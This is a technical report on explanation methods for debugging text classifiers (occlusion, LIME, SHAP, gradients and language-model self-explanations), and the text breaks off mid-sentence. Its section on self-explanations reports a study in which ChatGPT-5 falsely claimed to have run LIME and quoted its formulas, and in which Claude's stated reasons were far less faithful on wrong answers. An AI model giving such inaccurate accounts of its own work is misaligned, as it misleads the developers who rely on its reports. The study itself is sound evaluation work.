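# Explanation methods for debugging text classifiers: model-agnostic and model-specific approaches

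## What is a text classifier, and what does it mean to debug one?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and systems that route customer complaints, sort legal clauses or flag abusive comments. All text classifiers make mistakes, and to fix one, a developer first has to find its cause. Explanation methods help by scoring the words, the internal parts or the training examples behind a prediction. Model-agnostic methods use only the classifier's outputs, while model-specific methods also use what happens inside it.

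The search used to be easier. Fifteen years ago most text classifiers counted the words in a document, as Raschka recalls in *Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), and a typical one gave each word a learned weight. A developer could print the weights and see that "free" raised the spam score. But these classifiers ignored word order, so two sentences with the same words in a different order got the same score. Most current classifiers are transformers, neural networks that handle order and context well but have no such list of word weights to print.

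### How a transformer classifies a sentence

A classifier that labels comments toxic or not toxic might receive the comment "That was a sick goal, mate". The software first splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special classification token in front. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 of them in the widely used BERT-base model). At this stage, "sick" has the same embedding as it would in a doctor's note.

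A stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, then changes these vectors. For every position in the text, a head computes weights over all the positions and mixes their vectors using those weights. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After a few layers, the vector at "sick" carries information from "goal", which is how a transformer can tell whether "sick" means praise or illness. The vector at the classification token comes to carry information from the whole comment in the same way.

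In the last step, the classifier computes z = Wh + b, where h is the final vector of the classification token and W and b are learned numbers. The result is one raw score, or logit, per label. Suppose the logits are 1.9 for toxic and 0.4 for not toxic. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total. This gives toxic a probability of about 0.82, so the harmless comment gets the wrong label. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits, so a word can make "toxic" more probable just by lowering the logit for "not toxic". For this reason, the software library that Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpreto* explains logits rather than probabilities by default.

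This classifier is an encoder fine-tuned for one task. Developers take a network that has already learned from general text, attach a final layer, and train the whole network on labelled examples. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared such encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The encoders were competitive in accuracy and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The accuracy result may not hold for newer language models.

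When labelled examples are scarce, a developer can use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) used one to sort medical abstracts into five categories without any training on the task (hence "zero-shot"). They wrote five descriptions of each category and paired each abstract with every description. For each pair, the model produced logits for entailment, neutrality and contradiction, which a softmax turned into a probability of entailment. The researchers averaged the five probabilities for each category, applied another softmax to the averages and chose the category with the highest result. Because the averages lie between 0 and 1, the second softmax flattens them. Even if one category averaged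 1 and the other four averaged 0, the first would score only about 0.40. A developer should not read that score as the chance that the label is right. The wording of the descriptions can also cause errors, because the descriptions are part of the input.

Finally, a developer can put the text and the list of labels into a prompt for a large language model, which writes a label token by token. The model's logits cover its whole vocabulary, not just the labels. Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial interfaces typically return only the answer, or likelihood figures that differ from provider to provider. Raschka places Jev, a general classification service that appeared in September 2026, between large language models and classifiers built for one task. It is faster and cheaper than the first and far more general than the second.

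### Bugs and other causes of a wrong label

In ordinary software, a bug is an error in the code. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, define a bug more broadly as contamination anywhere in training or prediction that makes a model err or learn associations that lead to errors. By this definition, a classifier can have a bug before anyone has seen it fail. They also count repair as part of debugging, while some other researchers use the term only for finding the cause.

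A wrong label is not always the model's fault. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) worked with language models that label political texts according to a written codebook. For each common type of error, a reviewer reads five to ten affected texts alongside the codebook's rules. If the rules clearly support the reference label, which is the one counted as correct, the model erred. If they support the model's label, the reference label is wrong. Vague or contradictory rules need rewriting, and some disagreements need a new decision about what a label should cover. This review seems a sensible first step for any classifier, because explaining the model wastes time when the model is not at fault.

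It helps to keep five causes apart, because word-level explanations are much better at exposing some of them than others.

Mislabelled data is the most obvious cause of bugs. Suppose an annotator took "you absolute legend" for sarcasm and marked hundreds of such comments toxic. The trained classifier then flags "You absolute legend, thank you!" A word-level explanation would point the developer to "legend" but wouldn't show that bad labels caused the error. The training texts don't reveal the problem either. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026), a study of sentence-difficulty data in English and French, suggests that many mislabelled items are well-formed sentences. Poché and colleagues sketch a harder case, in which the words highlighted in an emotion classifier look sensible but the predictions are wrong because different data sources numbered the emotions differently.

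A shortcut is a feature that occurs with a label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. For example, if most of the toxic training comments came from a gaming forum where people sign off with "gg", the classifier might flag "Lovely evening everyone, gg". Word-level explanations work best on shortcuts like this, because the feature is a word that looks out of place once highlighted. 20Newsgroups, a real dataset of online discussion posts, contains similar shortcuts. Some punctuation marks are more common under one topic because of its contributors' writing habits, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe classifiers that use them as clues to the topic. A shortcut such as comment length would be harder to spot, since it doesn't depend on any single word.

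A classifier can fail because its training data lacked relevant examples. A model trained on old comments may label "go unalive yourself" as harmless because the slang came later. An explanation might give "unalive" a score near zero. A developer who knows the word could notice the problem, but the scores don't show that the model never learned it.

Fine-tuned encoders are particularly vulnerable to bad labels and thin coverage in their training data. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) compared two fine-tuned encoders with a prompted language model on sorting products from the online shop Flipkart into 351 labels. The language model received a shortlist of labels and rules for telling them apart. They measured macro F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed texts against false assignments and weights every label equally.

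| Training data | ModernBERT (fine-tuned) | RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | Prompted model with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and clean | 80.0 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| 20% of labels replaced | 60.0 | 61.0 | 72.1 |
| 10% of examples, about three per label | 23.2 | 31.8 | 70.2 |

Overlapping label definitions cause errors that clean data alone can't fully remove. If a moderation scheme has both "insult" and "harassment" and no rule for repeated insults, then "You're a liar and I'll tell you so every day" fits either. The explanation would highlight "liar" and "every day", which are reasonable words for both labels, so the developer would learn little. Gupta and colleagues attributed 31.2% of their best system's 737 remaining errors to labels that overlap in meaning, such as Western wear and fusion wear. Another 20.8% came from inconsistencies in the catalogue, where one pair of near-duplicate labels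 for car interiors alone produced 114 errors. In the medical study by Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues, the classifier found between 74.5% and 85.7% of the abstracts in each of four specific categories, but only 6% of those under "general pathological conditions", a label that overlaps with all the others. Sometimes the repair is to edit the definitions. Tai and Li rewrote two entries in a codebook for political violence without changing the model. On new texts, F1 for the catch-all category "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535 (on a scale from 0 to 1).

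Some texts do not contain enough information to determine the correct label. "Wow, great job" under a video could be praise or mockery, and nobody can tell which without the video. Better label definitions would not supply the missing information. An explanation that highlights "great" may correctly describe the classifier's computation without showing that the text is ambiguous. Human annotators are a better guide to ambiguity. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a text as ambiguous when its annotators, between them, judged more than one label valid.

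### What an explanation claims

The word-level explanations above are attributions, which score each token by how much it contributed to a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard formal definition. For a model F, an input x with n parts and a neutral baseline input x′, an attribution is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of part i to F(x) relative to the baseline. For text, the baseline might be an empty or fully masked comment. An attribution for the football comment might give "sick" +1.6, "goal" −0.3 and the other words roughly zero, with positive scores pushing the prediction towards "toxic".

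That is a local explanation, since it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by listing the words that most often push comments towards "toxic". Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, add an intermediate level for subgroups of texts, which they call cohorts. Somebody has to read local explanations one by one, but global ones can miss subtle faults, according to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni.

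An explanation can also convince people without being true. Researchers usually follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in distinguishing plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to a person, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Suppose the classifier flagged the football comment because of "mate", a word that happened to be common in its toxic training examples. A faithful explanation would highlight "mate", even though that would look odd. An explanation that highlights "sick" would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would lead the developer to investigate the wrong word.

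When an explanation looks odd, either the model or the explanation method may therefore be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably separate the two. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. These rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. A method clearly fails if it gives the same explanation after the model's weights are randomised, because it then explains nothing about the model. Otherwise faithfulness is a matter of degree, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from Jacovi and Goldberg.

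### Sorting methods by the access they need

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretability, defines model-agnostic methods as those that analyse only how a model's output changes when its input changes, without looking inside the model. Model-specific methods analyse parts of the model. In practice, which methods a developer can use depends on how much access they have to the classifier.

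| Access | What the developer can obtain | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | The winning label for any text | Editing the text to see whether the label flips |
| Probabilities or logits | A graded score for each label | Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP |
| Gradients | How fast a score changes as an embedding changes slightly | Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient |
| All internals | Attention weights, activations and parameters | Attention-based scores, Deep SHAP |

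A classifier's probabilities can show that a word matters even when removing it doesn't change the label. For example, if removing "sick" lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.82 to 0.55, the label stays "toxic", so a developer who sees only labels would miss the effect. This report calls a method model-agnostic if it needs only labels, probabilities or logits, and model-specific if it needs gradients or other internals.

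Published papers use these terms more loosely. Occlusion replaces one token at a time and records the change in the output, so it needs no access to the model's internals. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues define model-agnostic methods as those that use only inputs and outputs, but they list occlusion as "deep-learning-specific". Cesarini and colleagues similarly classify RISE as model-specific, although it works by hiding random parts of an image and comparing the outputs.

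Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the input, is harder to classify. Researchers usually call it model-specific, but it does not depend on any particular architecture. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation of Captum, a software library for attribution, lists it as suitable for "any model that can be represented as a differentiable function". Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical attributions, however different they are inside. The method is still model-specific in the access it needs, because a developer cannot obtain gradients through an interface that accepts only text and returns only outputs. Poché and colleagues describe gradients as the limit of ever smaller changes to the input, and such an interface allows a developer to swap one word for another but not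 to shift a word's embedding slightly.

SHAP includes both model-agnostic and model-specific methods because the name covers several ways of estimating the same quantity, the Shapley value, which is a rule from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes two model-agnostic ways to approximate it, including Kernel SHAP, and four that exploit a particular type of model. For a linear model with independent features, the value for feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), its weight times its difference from the average, which anyone with the weights can calculate directly. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the components of a neural network. A developer who can only get probabilities from a classifier through a commercial interface can run Kernel SHAP on it but not Deep SHAP, although both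 estimate Shapley values.

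## What can be learned from a classifier's outputs alone?

Model-agnostic attribution methods make changed copies of a text, called perturbations, usually by removing some words. They then use the classifier's outputs on those copies to give each word a score. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP differ in which copies they make and how they combine the outputs, and these choices can change the scores even for a two-word text.

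Take a sentiment classifier that reads "not bad". Let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is missing, and let b do the same for "bad". Suppose the classifier's score for "positive" is

f = −2b + 3nb

"Bad" lowers the score by 2. "Not" has no effect by itself, but adds 3 when it negates "bad". Four runs of the classifier are enough to find this out.

| Text | n | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
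| not | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | +1 |

An attribution has to divide the +1 for "not bad" between the two words, but no division is obviously right because the 3 comes from their combination.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one word at a time. If f(x) is the output for the whole text, the score of word i is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

A 20-word text therefore takes 21 runs. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) is an early source for the idea in text classification, and the method is still in use. *AISA* (2026), a safety framework for highway construction, applies the formula to the probability of the winning label to find which words in a written narrative supported that label. If removing "sick" from the football comment lowered the probability from 0.82 to 0.55, the word would score 0.27.

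Probabilities can hide a word's effect when the classifier is nearly certain. If removing a word narrows the gap between two logits from 7 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.993. An equal drop in the gap, from 1 to −1, would lower the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. If the classifier returns logits, it is safer to compare those before and after removing the word.

For "not bad", occlusion gives "not" a score of 1 − (−2) = 3 and "bad" a score of 1 − 0 = 1. Each score correctly measures how much the classifier's output drops when that word is removed. But the scores add up to 4, while the classifier's output for the whole text is only 1, because occlusion gives each word full credit for an effect that requires both.

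Removing one word at a time can understate the importance of words that have the same effect on the prediction. In "You idiot, you moron", either insult may be enough for the classifier to predict "toxic". Removing one leaves the other, so both can score near zero. A confident prediction in which no word seems to matter is a sign of this, and removing words in pairs would reveal it. A 20-word text has 190 pairs, which is few enough to test for a single text.

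*Representation Erasure* also proposes using occlusion for error analysis, where the developer looks for words in a misclassified text whose removal improves the decision. This is probably the easiest useful way to investigate a wrong label.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many words at once and works out each word's share statistically. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating the classifier near one text with a model simple enough to read. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the steps that the standard software follows:

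1. LIME lists the d different words in the text.
2. For each copy, it picks a number between 1 and d at random and deletes that many randomly chosen words, wherever they occur. By default it makes 5,000 copies.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the label in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more words are missing.
5. It finds the linear formula that best predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word.

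The linear formula is g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, where zⱼ is 1 if word j is in the copy and 0 if it is not. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π (f − g)²

The sum runs over all the copies, π is a copy's weight, f is the classifier's output and g is the formula's prediction. The coefficients w₁ to w_d are the attributions. LIME usually shows only the largest few, to keep the explanation easy to read.

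A copy that lacks a fraction t of the words gets the weight π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)), where the width ν is 0.25 by default. At that width, the weight is 0.98 for a copy missing a tenth of the words, 0.50 for one missing half, and 0.02 for one missing nine tenths.

On the four "not bad" texts, a fit with equal weights gives "not" a score of 1.5 and "bad" a score of −0.5, with w₀ = −0.75. The formula predicts 0.25 for "not bad" instead of 1, and its predictions for the other three texts are also off by 0.75. No linear formula could match all four, because none can represent that "not" matters only next to "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may be too non-linear, even close to the text, for a linear explanation to be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the user the result. A developer would do well to check that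 measure before reading the word scores.

The scores also depend on how the texts are weighted. If the empty text gets less weight and the other three keep equal weights, the score of "bad" rises. It passes zero when the empty text has a third of the weight of each other text. As the empty text's weight approaches zero, the scores approach 3 for "not" and 1 for "bad", the same as occlusion's. With LIME's default width and one copy of each text, the empty text gets a weight of about 0.0003, so the scores almost exactly match occlusion's.

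This can happen with real text as well as tiny examples. When Mardaoui and Garreau explained a real review at different widths, the score of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, but a developer can repeat the explanation at two or three widths and distrust any word whose score changes sign.

LIME behaves sensibly on classifiers simple enough to check by hand. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that if a classifier's rule depends on whether certain words are present, LIME gives those words large scores and the others scores near zero. For a linear model, a word's score is roughly its weight in the model multiplied by a measure of how prominent the word is in the text. Transformers are far from either case, so these proofs show that LIME meets a minimum standard but don't guarantee that it works on the classifiers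 that need explaining.

LIME's best-known debugging success was on a simple classifier of this older kind, which Ribeiro and colleagues trained on part of the 20Newsgroups data to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test texts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are parts of message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test score could not have revealed this shortcut, because the test texts had the same headers. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then picked up the names of frequent posters.

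### SHAP

SHAP's attributions are Shapley values. Imagine adding the words of a text one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes at each step. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S runs over every set of words that does not include word i, |S| is the number of words in the set, n is the number of words in the text, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

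"Not bad" has two orders. If "not" comes first, it changes the score by 0 and then "bad" changes it by 1. If "bad" comes first, it changes the score by −2 and then "not" changes it by 3. The averages are 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad", and they sum to the text's score of 1. This always works:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(whole text) − f(empty text)

This is because the changes in any single order lead step by step from the empty text to the whole one, so they must add up to the difference. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and meet two other conditions: a missing word must score zero, and if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score must not fall.

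Additive scores count every contribution exactly once, but each score can still be hard to interpret. The −0.5 for "bad" is the average of −2, its effect alone, and +1, its effect after "not", so it doesn't describe either situation. Occlusion is better for a developer who wants to know what would happen to this text without "bad". Shapley values are better for dividing a score among parts of a text, for example to find how much of a "toxic" score comes from a signature at the end of a comment.

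| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| LIME, empty text's weight near zero | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The match between Shapley values and equally weighted LIME does not generally hold for texts longer than two words. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that an equally weighted linear fit gives Banzhaf values, which average a word's effect over all sets of the other words, counting each set equally. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3, but its Banzhaf value is 1/4, because adding the word changes the output for only one of the four possible sets of the other two. The Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 instead of 1. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), LIME at its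 default widths is about as sensitive to changes in a classifier's outputs as Banzhaf values are.

#### The cost of exact values

The Shapley formula requires the classifier's output for every subset of a text's tokens. A text of 20 tokens has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) subsets, which would take about 17 minutes at a thousand runs a second. A text of 40 tokens would take about 35 years at the same speed.

A developer can make the problem manageable by averaging over a few hundred random orders instead of trying every one. The scores still add up correctly, because the changes within each order do, but they now depend on which orders are drawn. "Not bad" doesn't need sampling, but it shows the effect. In each random order, "bad" contributes either −2 or +1. With ten random orders, its average is positive about 17% of the time, although the true value is negative. Quadrupling the number of orders halves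 the typical error.

Kernel SHAP gets more out of each run. It fits a linear formula to copies of the text, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit includes every subset. For a copy that keeps k of n words, the weight is

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty text and the whole text, so the fit has to match both exactly. Among the rest, as *SPEX* (2025) notes, it favours copies with very few or most of the words masked. In a 20-word text, a copy with one word missing counts about 49,000 times as much as a copy with ten missing. LIME's weights, by contrast, only ever fall as more words go. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than sampling orders for similar accuracy.

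A developer can also group tokens into phrases. If a 20-token comment is divided into four phrases, there are only 16 subsets, so exact values are quick to compute. Grouping adds no randomness, but it can't show which word within a phrase matters. That is sometimes an advantage, as with "not bad", which scores +1 as a unit, so the score doesn't have to be divided between the two words. But grouping can also hide a shortcut, such as a stray "gg", in a phrase that looks harmless.

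Like those of any sampling method, LIME's results depend partly on chance. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compared LIME explanations of text classifiers with a reference explanation built from 5,000 altered copies of the text. It found the explanations unstable even when neither the text nor the classifier had changed, especially with few copies. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of different words in the text. In their experiments, on reviews with around 30 different words, LIME's scores matched the theory well with only 5,000 copies. For longer texts, running LIME twice with different random seeds is a simple way to check whether the scores are stable.

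### Unnatural texts

All these methods run the classifier on texts such as "was sick mate". LIME's copies of a text are missing just over half its words on average, and the Shapley formula even includes the empty text. The main objection to explaining a classifier by deleting words is that the training data contained nothing like these texts, so there is little reason to trust the classifier's outputs on them.

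Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that people expect an attribution to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but that removing words can create strange texts on which its outputs depend partly on accidents, such as the random numbers from which training started. Attributions computed from those outputs are affected by the same accidents. Earlier critics had made a different objection, that nobody can tell whether confidence drops because a word is missing or because the text has become strange. Hase and colleagues see no ambiguity for one particular trained model, since the word was removed and the output changed.

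Suppose a BERT model learns to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a developer replaces the word with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The word's score is the model's output for the word minus its output for the mask token. But the mask token never appeared in the sentiment data, so training on that data doesn't determine the model's output for it. If "great" gets a probability of 0.95 and the mask token happens to get 0.5, "great" scores 0.45. If a second training run gives the mask token 0.9 instead, "great" scores 0.05, even though both models learned the same thing about the word.

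#### Better ways to hide a word

One reply is to hide words in a way that disrupts the classifier less. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, in five ways, and measured how far accuracy fell. A smaller fall suggested that the altered texts were closer to the model's training data.

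The best results came from using the mask token and from setting the model's attention to the hidden words to zero. Compared with the best method, accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower on one task when the words were deleted, and up to 10.5 points lower when their embeddings were replaced with zeros. The worst method was to let a language model fill the gaps with likely words and average over the results, which was often more than 10 points behind the best. The comparison was not quite even, because the other methods used a majority vote over ten random choices of hidden words, while this one, being over ten times slower, used a single choice, according to the paper's supplement. Likely words can also lower accuracy by adding evidence for the wrong label, as when a model fills "The film was ___" with "terrible" in a positive review.

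Hase and colleagues prefer to solve this problem by training the classifier on texts with hidden words, so that such texts are no longer unlike its training data. They paired every training example with a copy that had the same label but kept only 5% to 50% of the words. Accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with hidden words rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of hiding method then made almost no difference.

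This is a good policy for a classifier that a team has yet to train. It helps less when a classifier has already made a mistake, because retraining produces a different model, which may not make the same mistake or may make it for another reason.

#### Searching for the important words

Hase and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the words that matter most to the output. One of their measures was how far the model's confidence falls when the chosen words, between 5% and 50% of the text, are hidden. They compared LIME with a search they designed, which also needs only the model's outputs. The search starts from a random choice of words, swaps one word at a time and keeps a swap only if the measure improves.

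Each method ran the model about 1,000 times per explanation. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, with models trained on partly hidden texts, removing the words found by the search lowered the model's confidence by 48 points. Removing LIME's words lowered it by 36, and removing the best of many random choices lowered it by 32. LIME did better than the other scoring methods, but it often did not beat random choice by much. On a second measure, how confident the model stays when it sees only the chosen words, LIME usually did worse than random choice. The search has an advantage because it optimises the quantity being measured. Even so, if a developer mainly wants a small set of words that would change the output, searching for it directly makes more sense than taking it from a linear fit. On long medical texts, the search took about 36 seconds per explanation on a single graphics card,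 and LIME took 18.

#### Neighbours written by a language model

Another response is to write natural texts instead of deleting words. Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *LLiMe*, point out that LIME's copies contain only words from the original text and may all get the same label, in which case they reveal little about where the classifier's prediction changes. LLiMe has a large language model write neighbouring texts that can include new words, and it ensures that these texts cover every label involved. It also suggests edits that would change the prediction.

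Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that free rewriting changes too much at once. If a paraphrase alters the word order, vocabulary and tone together, a linear fit can't separate their effects on the output. Their method picks the words to hide, then has a language model fill only those gaps. Half of the fillings are meant to keep the predicted label and half to change it. The method needs only 20 copies, all generated in one request to the language model, compared with LIME's 5,000.

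The methods were compared on 150 texts by checking whether each method's highest-scoring words were the ones human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Film-review sentiment | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
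| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and Mihaila and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a method gets no credit for exposing a shortcut. LIME's scores are also puzzling. A score of 0.255 means that it consistently ranked the marked words low, but if broken texts only added noise, it would score near 0.5.

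LLiMe is also close to useless for debugging toxicity classifiers. It produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful or offensive posts, probably because the language model's safety filters kept it from writing the paraphrases.

A more serious problem with natural neighbours is that the explanation can depend on the language model that writes them. A deletion method scores "bad" by comparing it with nothing, but if a language model replaces "bad" with "good", the score compares those two words and so depends on the replacement. LIME-LLM prompts for words that should change the label, and it favours hiding words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The explanation of the classifier can therefore reflect the language model's assumptions about which words matter. If the true cause of a prediction is an odd signature that readers would not connect with toxicity,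 plain deletion may find it more reliably, even though it produces broken sentences.

### Classifiers behind an interface

Many developers use a classifier that runs on another company's computers, such as the classification service Jev. Perturbation methods are the only attribution methods that work through such a classifier's interface.

A developer who sees only the classifier's outputs also has fewer remedies for unnatural texts. They can't set the classifier's attention to a word to zero or retrain it on masked copies, and they may have no way to send a mask token, which leaves deleting or rewriting words.

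Each copy of a text sent to the classifier is now a paid request. Explaining one 20-word text takes 21 requests with occlusion and 5,000 with LIME's default settings, so running LIME on a thousand misclassified texts would take five million requests. It makes sense to use occlusion on all of them first, then LIME or Kernel SHAP on the few where occlusion's scores look odd.

If the interface returns only a label, a word's Shapley value can even change sign. Suppose the "not bad" classifier returns 1 for "positive" when its score is above zero, and 0 otherwise. It then returns 1 for "not bad" and 0 for "not", "bad" and the empty text. Each word's Shapley value is now 0.5, so "bad" seems to make the text positive, although its value was −0.5 with the full scores. The calculation is correct, but the labels don't show that "bad" alone scores lower than an empty text.

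### Asking a language model to explain its own labels

When the classifier is a large language model, users can ask it which words mattered and get an explanation along with the label, with almost no extra computation. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested how good such self-explanations are.

The task was to decide whether two records, such as two shop listings for a camera, describe the same thing. This is text classification with two labels, match and non-match. The study covered ten datasets, three of them newly made so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, and three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each model gave an answer and a score for every field of the records (such as title or price) or for every word. The prompts simply asked for these, told the model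 to reason step by step, or included ten worked examples.

For comparison, they applied two perturbation methods, LEMON and CERTA, to the same decisions. LEMON is a version of LIME for pairs of records. CERTA copies values from other records into one record of the pair until the decision flips, then scores each field by how often changing it was necessary for the flip.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of fields or words, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded how well the model still did at matching. If the scores are faithful, performance should fall sharply early on, so a smaller area under the resulting curve is better. Self-explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.32 for fields and between 0.13 and 0.31 for words, while the perturbation methods almost always stayed below 0.1 for all three models. The test suits the perturbation methods because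 they also work by removing or replacing parts of the input. It is still useful for debugging, because a developer usually wants to know which parts of the input would change the decision if they were changed.

Self-explanations were also unstable. Each model ranked the same fields under the three prompts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between a model's rankings averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama. The scores for fields often had almost no relation to the scores for the words inside them. CERTA's field and word scores also agreed only weakly, averaging between 0.15 and 0.35 depending on the model, so some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of comparing words with fields.

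Teofili and colleagues then prompted the models to explain how they had arrived at their scores. Claude's replies described a rule of thumb and stated that it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5's replies usually claimed that it had run LIME and quoted the method's formulas, though several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama's explanation changed from one record to the next. None of the models had run such a method. LIME needs the model's outputs on many altered copies of the input, and a single reply doesn't contain them.

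The most worrying result for debugging is that, with two of the three prompts, Claude's self-explanations were far less faithful when its decision was wrong, by about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. With worked examples in the prompt, the gap shrank to 0.09. The other two models and the perturbation methods showed almost no gap. However, faithfulness on wrong answers is hard to measure this way. If performance means agreement with the true answer, removing the words that caused a mistake could improve performance, which would make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. This problem can't easily explain a large gap in only one model, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

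Perturbation methods, then, gave better explanations, but each altered copy was another call to a large language model. To cut the cost, Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid, Ellmer. It works in three steps:

1. Ellmer collects a self-explanation from each of the three prompts and notes the top-scoring fields or words.
2. It keeps those that appear most often: half of the fields, or five words. If their scores add up to too little, it adds more.
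3. It runs LEMON or CERTA on these alone and ignores the rest of the input.

The saving comes from having fewer combinations, since five words have only 32 subsets however long the record is. Ellmer used fewer tokens than the full perturbation methods, by a factor of up to ten according to the paper's abstract and ten to a hundred according to its results section. Faithfulness fell only slightly. The average difference with CERTA was 0.01, and over all the tests the full methods kept a small but statistically significant lead.

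Ellmer seems a good trade-off when the model's self-explanations roughly match the actual reasons for its predictions. They may not match when the model makes errors. For example, if a model relied on a stray formatting mark in one shop's listings but none of its self-explanations mentioned the mark, Ellmer could fail to test it, whereas occlusion would test it with one extra call.

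## What do gradients, attention and internal activations add?

A developer with access to the model can run it once on the original text and trace the result back through the layers, instead of running it on many altered texts. This often takes much less computation, and it doesn't require broken sentences. But the resulting scores depend on choices that are easy to overlook, such as the starting point for a comparison or the sign of a calculation.

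### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as one input number changes slightly. Neural network software computes gradients during training to work out how to adjust each parameter. The computation starts at the output and works back layer by layer, so researchers call it a backward pass. If it continues to the embeddings, one backward pass gives the gradient of the "toxic" logit with respect to every number in every token's embedding.

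A text can't contain half a word, but the formula for the "not bad" score, f = −2b + 3nb, also works for values of n and b between 0 and 1. Its gradients are

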